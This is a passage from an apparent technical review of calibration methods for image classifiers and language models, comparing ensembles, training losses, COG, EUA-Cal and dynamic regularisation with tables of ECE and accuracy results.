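Roschewitz and colleagues tested ensembles that averaged the predictions of three networks. Calibrating the networks with Textures often made the ensembles' calibration worse. It raised the ECE under shift on retina images, mammograms and tumour tissue, and harmed in-domain calibration even more. The researchers recommend ordinary temperature scaling of each network before averaging.

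A likely reason is that averaging already lowers confidence when the networks disagree. Suppose two networks give "cat" 90%, while the third gives "dog" 90% and "cat" 5%. The average for "cat" is 62%, although each network was 90% confident in its own answer. Networks usually disagree more often on unfamiliar inputs, so the ensemble's confidence drops there even without any outliers. A higher temperature can then lower it too far.

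Fitting the temperature after averaging usually improved in-domain calibration but worsened calibration under shift. The fit uses only in-domain images, so if averaging has made the ensemble underconfident on them, the temperature raises its confidence on all images, including shifted ones. Ensembles were better calibrated under shift than single networks, with or without post-training calibration. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results overall, though this requires training and running several networks.

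### Special training losses

The five training losses in the study were cross-entropy, label smoothing, focal loss, entropy regularisation, and a combination of label smoothing and entropy regularisation. Focal loss gives less weight to examples where the network already assigns a high probability to the correct class. Entropy regularisation subtracts 0.1 times the entropy of the predictions from the loss, which rewards uncertain predictions.

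After post-training calibration, none of the special losses consistently beat cross-entropy. Roschewitz and colleagues conclude that these losses are unnecessary if the developer can calibrate the network after training.

Without post-training calibration, the combined loss was clearly the best loss for shifted images. Among networks trained from random weights, it had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks, and its ECE on Living17 and Entity30 was half that of cross-entropy. Its results were not significantly different from those of post-training methods that used Textures. For fine-tuned foundation models, it was the best loss for shifted images on six tasks, but its in-domain calibration was often worse. Regularising on in-domain images can thus have a similar benefit and trade-off to calibrating with a few outliers after training.

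None of the five losses uses out-of-domain examples. The study did not test Outlier Exposure, the cosine terms of Mitros and Mac Namee, FALCON or CLOvE, so it does not show that these methods are unnecessary. It also measured calibration only on images from known classes, whereas many outlier terms are designed to produce low confidence on unrelated images.

Hendrycks and colleagues' calibration experiment has the opposite gap. They tested on unrelated images but used no outliers to train or calibrate their temperature-scaled baseline. Neither study makes a fair comparison, which would use the same outliers to train one network and only to calibrate another, then report the results separately for in-domain, shifted and unrelated inputs.

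### Auxiliary losses in VOLTA

Ray and Srivastava (2026), in *VOLTA*, also argue that extra training losses do little for calibration. Their classifier, VOLTA, takes features from a network pretrained on ImageNet and compares them with one learned vector, or prototype, per class. The cosine similarities, divided by a learned temperature, serve as logits. They removed four auxiliary losses from the classifier one at a time:

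- The margin loss increases the difference between the two most similar prototypes.
- The reconstruction loss trains an additional output to reproduce the prototypes.
- The diversity loss keeps the prototypes from pointing in similar directions.
- The contrastive loss brings together the features of images from the same class and separates those of other classes.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three training runs.

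| Version | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full classifier | 0.0244 | 86.2% |
| Without margin loss | 0.0225 | 86.1% |
| Without reconstruction loss | 0.0235 | 86.3% |
| Without diversity loss | 0.0232 | 86.3% |
| Without contrastive loss | 0.0238 | 86.4% |
| Fewer layers | 0.0324 | 84.6% |
| Temperature fixed at 1 | 0.0072 | 86.4% |

Removing any of the four losses changed the ECE by less than 0.002, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Three runs can easily be too few to detect a small effect, but a large benefit from any one loss seems unlikely in this setting.

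The rest of the evidence is weak. The ablation covers only CIFAR-10, and the paper defines the full classifier inconsistently, once with the auxiliary losses and once without. The full classifier's ECE is 0.0100 in the main comparison but 0.0244 in the ablation. Ray and Srivastava call temperature scaling essential, yet fixing the temperature at 1 gave the lowest ECE. The main comparison also favours VOLTA, because most of the competing methods used a small network trained on CIFAR-10 from random weights, without ImageNet features.

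None of the four losses uses outliers. Even the contrastive loss compares only in-domain images with each other, unlike the terms of Mitros and Mac Namee. VOLTA therefore supports testing each added term separately, but it provides no direct evidence about outlier terms.

### A slower final layer

Two papers from October 2026 show that training can improve calibration without outliers. In *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) keep the ordinary cross-entropy loss and training images but give the final layer a lower learning rate than the rest of the network (100 times lower for a ResNet-101 on CIFAR-100). They treat this layer as a calibrator that changes slowly while the rest of the network adapts to it. Their method, COG, needs no calibration set and adds only one setting.

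The table gives their results on CIFAR-100 and on its distorted version, CIFAR-100-C.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Accuracy, distorted | Brier score, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 65.0% | 0.266 | 0.60 | 45.9% | 0.92 |
| Temperature scaling | 65.0% | 0.189 | 0.53 | 45.9% | 0.81 |
| Label smoothing | 65.8% | 0.041 | 0.48 | 47.1% | 0.71 |
| COG | 70.5% | 0.080 | 0.41 | 44.1% | 0.77 |

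COG had the highest in-domain accuracy and the best in-domain Brier score, but label smoothing had a lower ECE and did better on distorted images. COG's better in-domain calibration did not extend to CIFAR-10-C, where it lowered accuracy from 74.3% to 68.8% and worsened the Brier score from 0.45 to 0.50.

Temperature scaling performed surprisingly badly in this comparison. It left an ECE of 0.189 on CIFAR-100, while Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE of a similar network on the same dataset to 0.013 with the same method. The fitted temperature may have been far from the best value, which would exaggerate COG's advantage. Matrix scaling, another post-training method, replaces the single temperature with a full linear transformation of the logits. It reached an ECE of 0.007 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.053 for COG, but raised the ECE to 0.502 on CIFAR-100.

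The learning rates may be a simpler explanation for part of COG's result. Kalampalikis and colleagues divided both rates by ten every 10 epochs, so the network changed very little after the first 30 or 40 of its 300 epochs. Stopping training early also limits how much confidence grows on examples the network already classifies correctly.

### Preserving early uncertainty

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, use early stopping more directly. They found that calibration is often best partway through training, after which accuracy rises slightly and the ECE grows. Their method, EUA-Cal, saves the network at the epoch with the lowest validation ECE, then trains again with two added terms:

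$$\mathcal{L} = \text{cross-entropy} + \alpha\, \text{KL}(p^{\text{early}} \,\|\, p) + \beta\, \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

Here $p^{\text{early}}$ is the saved network's prediction for the same training image. The distribution $q$ comes from the similarity between the image's features in the saved network and the average features of each class.

As with uniform targets, the best prediction is a weighted average of the targets:

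$$p_k = \frac{y_k + \alpha\, p^{\text{early}}_k + \beta\, q_k}{1 + \alpha + \beta}$$

For example, let $\alpha = \beta = 0.2$. If the saved early network assigns a probability of 99% to the correct class of an easy image and the feature similarities assign it 95%, the target for that class is 99%. For a difficult image, where these probabilities are 60% and 50%, the target is 87%. Label smoothing that spreads 5% of the probability evenly over ten classes would give both images a target of 95.5%. EUA-Cal therefore reduces confidence mainly where the early network was uncertain.

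In the following table, the image classifier is a ResNet-50 and the language model is Llama 3 8B. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge are sets of science questions. The last three rows show how the language model performed on other question sets after fine-tuning on ARC-Easy.

| Test data | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, label smoothing | ECE, EUA-Cal | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, EUA-Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
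| CIFAR-10 | 0.034 | 0.037 | 0.005 | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.092 | 0.040 | 0.013 | 76.8% | 77.7% |
| ARC-Easy | 0.065 | 0.038 | 0.017 | 92.8% | 92.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (shifted) | 0.183 | 0.187 | 0.093 | 79.8% | 77.6% |
| SciQ, science (shifted) | 0.067 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| CommonsenseQA (shifted) | 0.254 | 0.218 | 0.125 | 72.1% | 73.1% |

EUA-Cal roughly halved the ECE on shifted questions without using any outliers. An ECE of 0.125 on CommonsenseQA is still high, so in-domain training solves only part of the problem. On CIFAR images, EUA-Cal also had a lower ECE than most of the other methods at every level of distortion.

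Replacing the early network with a later, more accurate one raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.013 to 0.062. The benefit therefore depends on the early network's uncertainty, and softer labels alone are not enough. However, the main comparisons do not include temperature scaling, which could achieve much of the in-domain improvement with far less computation. EUA-Cal also needs labelled validation data to choose the epoch, and temperature scaling could use the same data.

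These terms improve detection less. With CIFAR-10 as the in-domain data and CIFAR-100 as the unrelated data, EUA-Cal raised the AUROC only from 0.874 to 0.892. Hendrycks and colleagues improved detection much more by training on outliers, although they used different networks and test sets.

### Detecting errors on familiar images

A system that passes doubtful cases to a person relies on wrong predictions having lower confidence than correct ones, including on in-domain images. Ray and Srivastava cite Xia and Bouganis, who found that many methods for detecting out-of-domain inputs make it harder to tell correct in-domain predictions from wrong ones.

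Outlier Exposure can have this effect where outliers overlap with the in-domain data. In the earlier ten-class example, equal weights of outliers and in-domain examples lowered the optimal confidence on a clear image from 0.95 to 0.525. The optimal confidence on an ambiguous image with a true probability of 0.60 and no outliers nearby stays at 0.60. A system that sends the least confident predictions to a person would therefore pick the clear image, although the network is wrong eight times as often on images like the ambiguous one.

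A network may wrongly assign higher confidence to an ambiguous image than to another image. If both predictions spread their remaining probability evenly over the other classes, the ambiguous image keeps the higher confidence at any temperature, so scaling with a single temperature cannot correct the ranking.

*OpenMix* (2023) proposes a training method that uses outliers to help detect a classifier's own errors. It notes earlier claims that no existing method detects both these errors and out-of-domain inputs well, and reports that its own method does. It also reports strong results under distribution shift and when some classes have far fewer examples than others. Training on outliers therefore need not harm error detection, but the effect depends on how the loss uses them. Neither better error detection nor better outlier detection implies better calibration.

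### Difficult training images instead of outliers

In *Selective Learning*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe how to use outliers effectively for calibration as an open problem. They argue that there are so many possible outliers that a developer has to select some, and that these may not represent the inputs the network will receive in use.

Their method, dynamic regularisation, looks for difficult examples within the training set instead. It assumes that a small share $\eta$ of the training data lies beyond what the network can classify reliably:

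$$P = (1 - \eta)\, P_{\text{in}} + \eta\, P_{\text{out}}$$

Here $P_{\text{in}}$ is the distribution of examples the network can learn, and $P_{\text{out}}$ is the distribution of difficult ones, such as ambiguous images. The developer chooses $\eta$ because the true share is unknown. The method trains the network to be confident on easy examples and rewards high entropy on examples the network is likely to get wrong. Label smoothing, by contrast, lowers confidence on easy examples too, which can make a network underconfident.

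CogCalib does almost the reverse of dynamic regularisation when fine-tuning language models, since it penalises confidence only on examples the model already answers well. The two methods address different causes of overconfidence. CogCalib limits how much confidence grows after the model has learned an example, whereas dynamic regularisation discourages the network from memorising examples that it cannot learn in a general way.

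Han and colleagues expect difficult training images to resemble the difficult images the network will be given in use. This is plausible for blurred or ambiguous pictures of known classes. It is less likely for images from a new camera or an unfamiliar hospital, or of an object from an unknown class, because the training set may contain no information about them.
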